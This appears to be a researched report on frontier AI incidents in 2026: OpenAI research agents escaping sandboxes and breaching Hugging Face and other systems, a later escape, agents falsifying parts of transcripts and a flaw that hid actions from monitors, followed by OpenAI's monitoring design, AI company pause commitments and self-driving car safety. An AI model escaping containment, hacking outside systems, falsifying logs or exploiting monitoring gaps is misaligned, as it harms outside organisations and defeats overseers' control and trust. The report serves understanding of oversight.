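OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, six days after the break-in ended, and concerned a different attack. ExploitGym agents were still running, and some had gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved. On July 20, the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident.

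### The pauses in training

By July 25, OpenAI had halted all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also paused some work on models it still meant to develop or sell.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | Case by case; many Astra workloads were still waiting on August 18 |
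| Two weeks, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After two weeks; OpenAI did not give the exact dates |
| After the July incident | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | August 28 |
| About September 20 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | October 1, after 11 days |

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the August pause, and OpenAI moved safety research into the new, stricter environments first. OpenAI could also give a paused model's computing power to other models, as it did with Astra's, so a pause of this kind sets back its work less than its length suggests. OpenAI nevertheless wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. On September 1 it was still holding back some small experimental runs.

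The September halt, the broader of the two, followed a second escape. A model training in an environment meant to have no internet connection used a configuration error to get online and reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI used the halt to have teams of its own agents attack its defences, and fixed the flaws they found before restarting.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic wrote in an August 31 post that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. At both companies the harm came from tests of hacking ability, but Anthropic's case involved nothing comparable to OpenAI's hundreds of cooperating agents. Engadget's *OpenAI says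 it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also mentions reports of AI misbehaviour at Google. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The number of known incidents depends on how thoroughly each company has searched its records, so it is a poor guide to whose agents behave worst.

### Training without the live internet

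After July, OpenAI cut many of the connections between its research systems and the internet, but kept some that it used for measurements, logs and logins. In tests, its agents attacked the remaining connections and found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. On October 23, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it would train its frontier models with no internet access.

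Agents now practise in what OpenAI calls an "offline world" of saved web pages. They can still use browsers and write code, but they run inside virtual machines, which separate them from the underlying computer, and further barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Agents may communicate only when they have permission. OpenAI keeps testing these barriers by having its strongest models try to break them.

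According to Engadget, OpenAI believes that training and most evaluations do not need the live internet. If so, the access its agents had before July was mostly a convenience, and OpenAI could have adopted the safer design earlier by paying for the engineering. Replacing live sites with saved pages still makes training less realistic. A saved shop page can't run out of stock or reject a payment, and OpenAI sells agents that have to handle such problems. The company plans to restore wider access once its safeguards justify it, but has not explained what safeguards would be sufficient.

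In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed the offline rule and acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases. It also concluded that a developer should not rely on isolation alone to contain a very capable model, which makes monitoring as important as isolation.

### How the new monitoring works

The system starts with a check that takes little computing power and uses more only where something looks wrong. Small classifiers called activation probes examine the model's internal activity at every token. If they flag anything, a reviewing model reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. A more powerful investigating agent can then read the whole transcript. For sensitive work, another stage compares the transcript with network records to determine whether to alert a person.

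The probes may miss kinds of misbehaviour they weren't trained to detect. OpenAI therefore also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through, Diario TI reports. This sample is much more likely to include part of a long campaign than part of a brief one. If the system samples each stretch of activity separately, a single bad stretch has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer, while the chance that at least one of 50 bad stretches does is about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The reviewer must still detect the problem.

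For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This rule addresses the failure in June more directly than faster detection does. The old tools had raised an alert two weeks before the breach, but the staff who investigated it let the run continue because they weren't required to stop it.

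OpenAI's monitoring system may not cover all work with models like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, and most work with models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. In August, OpenAI had required monitoring for all training and evaluations with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model that led the attack was about the size of Sol, so a similar model might now be in the group for which OpenAI claims to monitor only "most" work.

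### The replay of the July incident

OpenAI tested the new monitors by replaying the activity from July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, Business Today reports. OpenAI believes staff could have stopped the agents "well before our models were able to access external services", according to The Tribune.

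That claim is hard to reconcile with the timeline in OpenAI's August report. There, the agents' first successful internet access after the server was rebuilt came about 76 hours before they first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers. An alert some 30 hours before the breach would have come nearly two days after that first access. By then the agents had also broken into a test application run by another company's customer. OpenAI may be dating the escape from a later, more serious step, or "more than 30 hours" may be a considerable understatement. In either case, the alert would have left plenty of time to protect Hugging Face, but perhaps not enough to keep the agents away from every outside system.

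A replay is also an easy test. OpenAI had studied the incident for three months before it published the result, and could use what it learned to improve its monitors. The replay shows that the new system can catch an attack like the one in July, which involved hundreds of agents and tens of thousands of messages, but a single careful agent would leave much less evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the replay.

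The monitors also depend on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it appear that they had run a different command. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs that its monitors and graders read. Both statements can be true if OpenAI kept a separate record that the agents could not change, but a monitor that read the falsified version would have been misled.

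### The escape in September

The September escape is better evidence than the replay because it was real and OpenAI did not know it was coming. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. In July, the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for days, and OpenAI learned of it only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

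Detection had clearly improved, but containment had failed again. OpenAI had paused training in August specifically to harden these environments, yet a configuration error let a model get online a few weeks later. Tests before the October restart found further ways out. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, though this does not rule out routes that take more effort.

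It is also a single event that the monitors caught. An escape that they missed would not appear in OpenAI's figures. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier that year, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

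### Before or after visible harm

OpenAI adopted most of its expensive safeguards only after the breach. It had known since May that agents were getting onto the internet against the rules, but it did not widen its monitoring or cut its clusters off from the internet until another company had been harmed. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic's, which came soon after.

There are exceptions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company had earlier paused internal use of a very persistent model after the company itself noticed unwanted actions. On August 7, OpenAI also extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools before the model was known to have hurt anyone.

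The clearest sign of change is that OpenAI reacted more cautiously to the second of two incidents it discovered itself. In July it learned that agents had taken administrator control of one of its servers, and it resumed the tests two days later. In September a model got limited internet access and did no reported damage, but OpenAI stopped frontier reinforcement learning for 11 days. By then regulators and the press were watching closely, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from a new view of the risk and how much from a desire to avoid another public failure.

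## What became of promises to pause

OpenAI decided on its 2026 training pauses after something had gone wrong. A developer can also decide in advance, by publicly promising to stop if a model becomes dangerous before the protections against it are ready. This is self-binding, in which people limit their later choices because they expect to choose badly under pressure. In the week before a launch, managers know roughly what the company will lose by delaying, while the harm a delay might prevent is uncertain and would fall mostly on outsiders. Two years before the launch, it is easier to agree on where to stop because there is no finished product to protect.

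The drawback of writing a rule early is that the company knows less when it writes it. Keeping to an outdated rule may mean losing months guarding against a danger that turned out to be small. But a company that can rewrite a rule whenever it looks outdated is hardly bound by it. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. A company that writes its own safety policy has no one to hold it to the policy in this way when it wants to change it.

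### From threshold to safeguard

AI companies put these promises in safety frameworks, which are public policies that specify which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and built it on "if-then" commitments, as Anthropic (2026) explains in a post on the latest rewrite.

Biological weapons are the best-developed example. A model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make and use such a weapon. Staff test new models for this ability. If a model has it, the company must hold the model back until classifiers block dangerous answers and security is strong enough to keep criminals from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 covered its early models, and ASL-3 was stricter. Anthropic left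 ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details later.

The procedure can fail at each step. Anthropic found that its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and by the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. A company may also reach a threshold when nobody knows how to build the safeguard it requires. Even when the test and the safeguard are clear, the company itself decides whether to stop.

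### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as writing in 2023 that its system of levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Semafor describes a stricter promise, to stop training past a threshold unless Anthropic could be certain that the AI would be safe. Under the wording PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic could continue training as long as it complied with procedures it had written itself.

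Anthropic (2026) lists small breaches from the first year in its log of the policy's versions. For example, it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. The October 2024 version extended the testing interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work.

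That version also loosened one of the triggers. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could act autonomously at a certain level would have automatically needed stricter safeguards. From October 2024, such a model would only prompt further tests, since Anthropic no longer thought that these abilities called for ASL-3. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, because its addition to the total risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate.

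On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers covered by its ASL-3 security standard. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, so it no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model weights. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3.

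Anthropic called the change minor, and there is a case for that, since it designed ASL-3 mainly against people with modest resources and a determined insider is one of the hardest threats to stop. But the timing is awkward, because a requirement set in advance is supposed to hold at launch. Anthropic could have delayed Opus 4 until it met the old standard. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Opus 4 would have failed that standard, or by how much.

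The launch also provides the best evidence that the policy worked. Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution, before establishing whether Opus 4 had crossed the biological threshold, because it could no longer rule this out. It could easily have used the uncertainty as a reason to delay the safeguards. Earlier that year, Anthropic had found that one version of its classifiers raised the computing needed to run a model by about 24% and the share of ordinary requests the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. It gave no total for the burden of the ASL-3 safeguards on its operations, but later described that burden as reasonable. It also credits the policy with leading staff to build better classifiers than they otherwise would have.

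Because the safeguards were ready in time, the promise to pause never had to operate.

### The significant lead

Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A promise to delay survives only in an appendix on competitors, and it applies to "highly capable" models, those that reach Anthropic's threshold of compressing two years of AI progress into one.

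| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their safety |
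| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These conditions don't commit Anthropic to a delay if the leading companies are close together and one of them is careless. The word "every" makes the second condition hard to meet. If each of four competitors had an independent 70% chance of being able to make the argument, all four could do so only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them, and it concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

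Anthropic's main reason was that a company that pauses alone may leave the world less safe. It wrote that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" in that case, and the careful company would lose its ability to do research on the strongest models. According to Semafor, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new system replaced "tying [ourselves] to the mast" with more flexible responses.

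Anthropic gave other reasons too. The thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to pass them easily, but it said it preferred to admit the problem before reaching them.

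That is a fair point in its favour, since a company that wanted only to protect its reputation could have kept the pledge and weakened the tests. Anthropic also added a duty to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. When it relies heavily on the argument that others are just as dangerous, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one of these, an automated search for jailbreaks to rival its outside bounty hunters, in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic had chosen goals it thought achievable, and this one did not require it to hold anything back.

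Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* moved slightly back towards the old promise. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. By July it had gone further, writing in version 3.4 that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. This signals an intention but does not oblige Anthropic to take any particular action.

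### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership could reject them, with a committee of the board overseeing the decision.

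OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a revision on April 15, 2025. The revision kept only the High and Critical levels and added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The conditions were that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

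The clause makes sense for some dangers. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to help. But OpenAI decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, and it would make that judgement when it had most to gain from a launch. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, is similar. It lists "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. In the first version, the company said it would put further deployment or development on hold, or take additional steps such as more precise tests, if a model came close to one of these levels before the protections were ready. In a February 2025 revision, it described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption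 of them might depend on whether others adopted them. OpenAI added a similar condition that April. All three companies then had one, so one careless developer could give each of them grounds to relax its protections.

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post criticizing the framework, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. The company therefore had to set its standards while the model was already in training.

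OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), some of the model's training and testing already met the stricter standards by August 18, while a significant number of other tasks were still waiting. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and described the required safeguards. It could therefore argue that the duty to halt never applied, because it had the safeguards by the time it made the finding. That argument is consistent with the commitment's wording, but it means that a company can avoid the duty to halt by taking longer to decide that a model has reached the Critical level.

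OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, went further than the company's old rules, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the model's level. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that engineers make for aircraft and nuclear plants. But OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and offered only initial guidelines, with a framework to come later. By early December it had apparently not published a finished replacement for the old rules. This matters for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached the High level for AI self-improvement in November. In the April 2025 version, according to the critical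 post, that level triggers security controls but no special safeguards for release.

### One-fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made a different kind of promise in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. The promise did not depend on any threshold or test, so OpenAI would need to give up scarce computing power from the start.

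OpenAI promised 20% of the computing it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, which could be much less than 20% of the computing it used in that time. Suppose it had secured 100 units, so that the promise was worth 20. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 1,500 over the four years, and the promised 20 would be about 1.3% of the total.

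OpenAI seems to have given the team less computing power than it promised. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team's computing budget had never come close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

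Most of the sources were anonymous, and some may have left on bad terms. OpenAI also does alignment research outside that team, which might count towards the 20% on a broad definition. But the company had never explained how it would calculate that figure, and it has published no accounts that would let outsiders check. That makes it easy for the company to abandon the promise without formally deciding to.

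### What the companies did pay for

Anthropic and OpenAI each kept a promise even though doing so was burdensome. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 before it was sure that it had to, and has kept and improved those safeguards since. OpenAI had promised to protect Critical models during development as well as at release, and in August 2026 it began doing so more than three weeks before it confirmed Astra's level. OpenAI says this delayed its frontier research. But the breach of Hugging Face had already given it a strong reason to act, so it is unclear how much the framework influenced its decision.

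Anthropic then accepted a delay that its policy did not require. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining by six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to build better protection for its model weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research the next one. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delays costly and said that no security or safety risk had prompted them. Anthropic had listed its shares only 11 days earlier, which makes the voluntary delay harder to dismiss as publicity, though the company gave no figure for the loss.

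Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it makes short-term sacrifices sometimes but not always. He gives a recent example of a promise only partly kept. In September Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI followed. Both have let evaluators in, but Zvi thinks they are withholding some of the promised access to protect their trade secrets.

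### Whether the promises failed because they would bind

A cynical explanation is that companies make promises when they are easy to keep and rewrite them when keeping them is about to become hard. The timing fits this explanation. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before having to meet it. On February 10, 2026, it wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and two weeks later it replaced the policy that contained the threshold. OpenAI began rewriting its framework when Astra approached the highest level.

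Timing alone is weak evidence, though, because a company also learns the most about a rule when it first has to apply it. Anthropic could not have known in 2023 how ambiguous its tests would be. The cynical explanation also fits poorly with ASL-3, where Anthropic took on a burden it could plausibly have avoided.

The companies' explanation is that pausing alone would not reduce the risk. This explains the wording of version 3.0 and of OpenAI's competitor clause well, since both depend on what rivals do. It does not explain why OpenAI failed to provide computing power for alignment research, which is useful whatever other companies do, and Anthropic did not give it as the reason for excluding insiders from its security standard. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, it admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It was already obvious in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge, that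 rivals might carry on.

Both companies' actions later in 2026 further weaken the argument about rivals. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Yet his company unilaterally delayed its next model. OpenAI likewise says that pausing training set it back competitively, and that it did so without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Evidently both think a lone pause can be worthwhile if it is short and the company decides when it ends. The argument about rivals is much stronger against an open-ended pause, which could last for years if nobody knows how to build the missing safeguard.

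So the concern about rivals was probably sincere, but it justified a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. Anthropic could have promised to pause for up to six weeks whenever a safeguard was missing, whatever its competitors were doing, and kept the condition about a significant lead only for longer pauses. The November delay suggests it could have managed such a pause.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing work after a serious security alert is already limited in this way. The trigger is clear and a single pause causes little disruption, so managers have less reason to rewrite the rule when it applies, though they can still do so without outside approval. California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic meets such requirements through a separate document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In an essay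 reported on December 1, OpenAI's leaders proposed common standards that would require every company to prove its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a set level of capability, but they left open who would enforce the standards.

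## Uber, Tesla and Waymo: the same choice in self-driving cars

Companies developing self-driving cars had to choose between speed and safety years before frontier AI developers did, and official investigators have examined some of the results. Uber, Tesla and Google's Waymo had to decide how much protection to provide against software failures.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. An employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not write safety rules, spent 20 months on the case. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving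 System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 44.6–44.8 | The classification switches repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The classification returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around her |
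| 1.2 | 43.2 | The classification returns to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path, and the system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for such people.

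### Why the car did not brake

Uber had designed the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. Braking hard for no reason is dangerous, and other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded since September 2016. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, or applying the brakes very abruptly, the system waited while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act. But it did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision when the delay ended, the system would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

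The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, and it travelled about 19 metres during that second. Police tests found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it from 43.2 mph in about 21 metres. Full braking at the start of the delay might just have stopped the car in time. But brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car would more likely have hit at a much lower speed.

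The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its factory system switched on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations the car slowed enough for her to get out of its way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the maximum speed for which Volvo had designed the pedestrian function. However, when Thatcham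 Research, a British organisation, recreated the situation on a test track, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it cut the crew to one, which let it run more cars. General Motors' Cruise used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

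On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

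Uber had evidence that its operators might not pay attention. It seldom watched the videos it recorded of them, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it still caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, and dismissed nine of them. Each of Uber's three decisions had a practical reason, but together they left the car dependent on one person's attention. Uber's self-driving group had no safety department to consider those decisions together.

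### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended its permission to test a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car carried two people again, and a camera triggered a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber also removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It resolved the technical conflict within nine months by moving its own radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system's braking commands would take priority. Uber therefore had a safer option before the crash, which would have required some engineering work and paying a second operator in each car. Removing the delay did not increase false alarms at 25 mph, though that is weak evidence about Uber's earlier test speed of 45 mph.

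In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Like OpenAI's replay of the attack on Hugging Face, the simulation tested a fix on a failure the company had already studied. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer.

### Tesla's decision to remove radar

Tesla sells its automation to private owners, who must watch the road and be ready to take over. Electrek (2021) reported that in May 2021 Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y in North America and warned that some features would be limited at first. It did the same with the Model S and Model X in 2022. *Tesla all in for computer vision* describes Tesla as the only major developer of autonomous vehicles to rely on cameras alone. Most others also used radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

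The engineering case for cameras is that people drive by sight and that cameras, unlike radar, can read signs and lane markings. A car with several kinds of sensor also needs a way to choose which to rely on when they disagree. Suppose radar indicates an obstacle under a bridge while the cameras show a clear road. The car may brake for nothing if it acts on the radar, but if it always relies on the cameras, the radar adds little. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, reportedly argued that eight cameras were enough without radar.

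The Tempe crash gives this argument some support, because Uber's car had cameras, radar and lidar and still kept changing its classification of Herzberg. But the fault lay in how Uber's software combined and retained the readings. Volvo's factory system also combined a camera with radar, and in simulation it usually avoided hitting her. Radar measures distance and speed directly and works in glare and fog, when cameras are weakest.

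Some Tesla engineers made this objection at the time, according to a March 2023 *Washington Post* investigation. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* reports that they feared raindrops or bright sunlight on the cameras would cause accidents. Just Auto reports that Musk wanted to cut the cost of radar during a supply shortage, and that "some Tesla engineers were aghast" and asked a former executive how to talk him out of it. These accounts all come from the *Post*'s investigation. CarExpert's *Poor culture at Tesla led to unsafe technology* adds that Tesla also disabled the radar in cars it had already built. Disabling it saved nothing on parts, so Musk probably believed the technical argument as well, though running one version of the software is also cheaper.

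Complaints of "phantom braking", in which a car slows sharply for no reason, later surged. Gizmodo Australia reports that some of the newspaper's sources blamed the lack of radar. But more owners were using Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) at the same time, so the rise in complaints does not establish that the lack of radar was the cause.

### What regulators have found about Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation of FSD in October 2024. In March 2026 the agency moved the investigation to a more thorough stage, an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. According to NHTSA (2026), the suspected defect is that FSD fails to detect when visibility has become too poor for the system and fails to warn the driver. The agency counted nine crashes, one of them fatal.

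NHTSA told Reuters that Tesla began using this detection system when it switched to cameras alone, according to Fox 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026). Tesla has since updated the system, but the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. The suspected fault is close to what the engineers had warned about.

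It is still unclear whether removing radar made Teslas more dangerous overall. Calculating a rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how far the cars drove on FSD in poor visibility, and nobody has published a comparison of otherwise identical cars with and without radar. Electrek notes that NHTSA is also investigating 58 incidents in which cars on FSD broke traffic laws, such as by running red lights. Poor visibility may not have caused those. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the agency was still asking Tesla about the visibility problem on July 2, 2026.

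### Why Google gave up on driver assistance

Years before Tesla removed its radar, Google dropped a plan to sell a system that drove on highways while a person supervised. The system would have been a quick way to get a product on the market, as Lincoln Daily News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature* explains. In a trial that began in late 2012, Google lent modified Lexus cars to employees for their commutes. The volunteers promised in writing to pay attention all the time and knew that cameras were recording them.

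People testing Waymo's driver-assistance system soon stopped watching the road. One turned round to search the back seat for a laptop at 65 mph, according to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). Another fell asleep at about 56 mph. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in a speech published by Waymo (2019) that video of the sleeping driver led the company to end the project after a few weeks of testing. He concluded that the better a driver-assistance system gets, the more people trust it when they shouldn't.

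Google considered ways to keep drivers alert, but inattentive drivers are slow to take back control. It cited research in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a NHTSA study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. At 65 mph, a car covers about 0.3 miles in 17 seconds. The driver also has to work out what is happening on the road before deciding what to do.

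Google decided in 2013 to build only cars that needed no human driver. It gave up early sales of a driver-assistance product and did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020. It had spent $1.1 billion on the project by 2015, which few start-ups could have afforded. It also had a commercial reason to aim for full autonomy, since driverless cars could carry people who cannot drive. Even so, it acted on its camera recordings before anyone had been hurt, whereas Uber had similar recordings and seldom watched them.

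### Paying for several kinds of sensor

Waymo kept cameras, radar and lidar. It has not published what the full set costs, but Krafcik said in 2019 that its new lidar improved cost per function by another order of magnitude over the previous generation.

A taxi company can bear this cost more easily than a private owner. If extra sensors cost a hypothetical $20,000, they would add 8 cents a mile to the cost of a taxi that drives 250,000 miles over its life. An owner who drives 60,000 miles before selling the car would pay 33 cents a mile, less whatever the sensors add to the resale price. Tesla therefore had a stronger reason than Waymo to remove hardware, although the radar it dropped was only one part of such a sensor set.

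### Waymo's crash record

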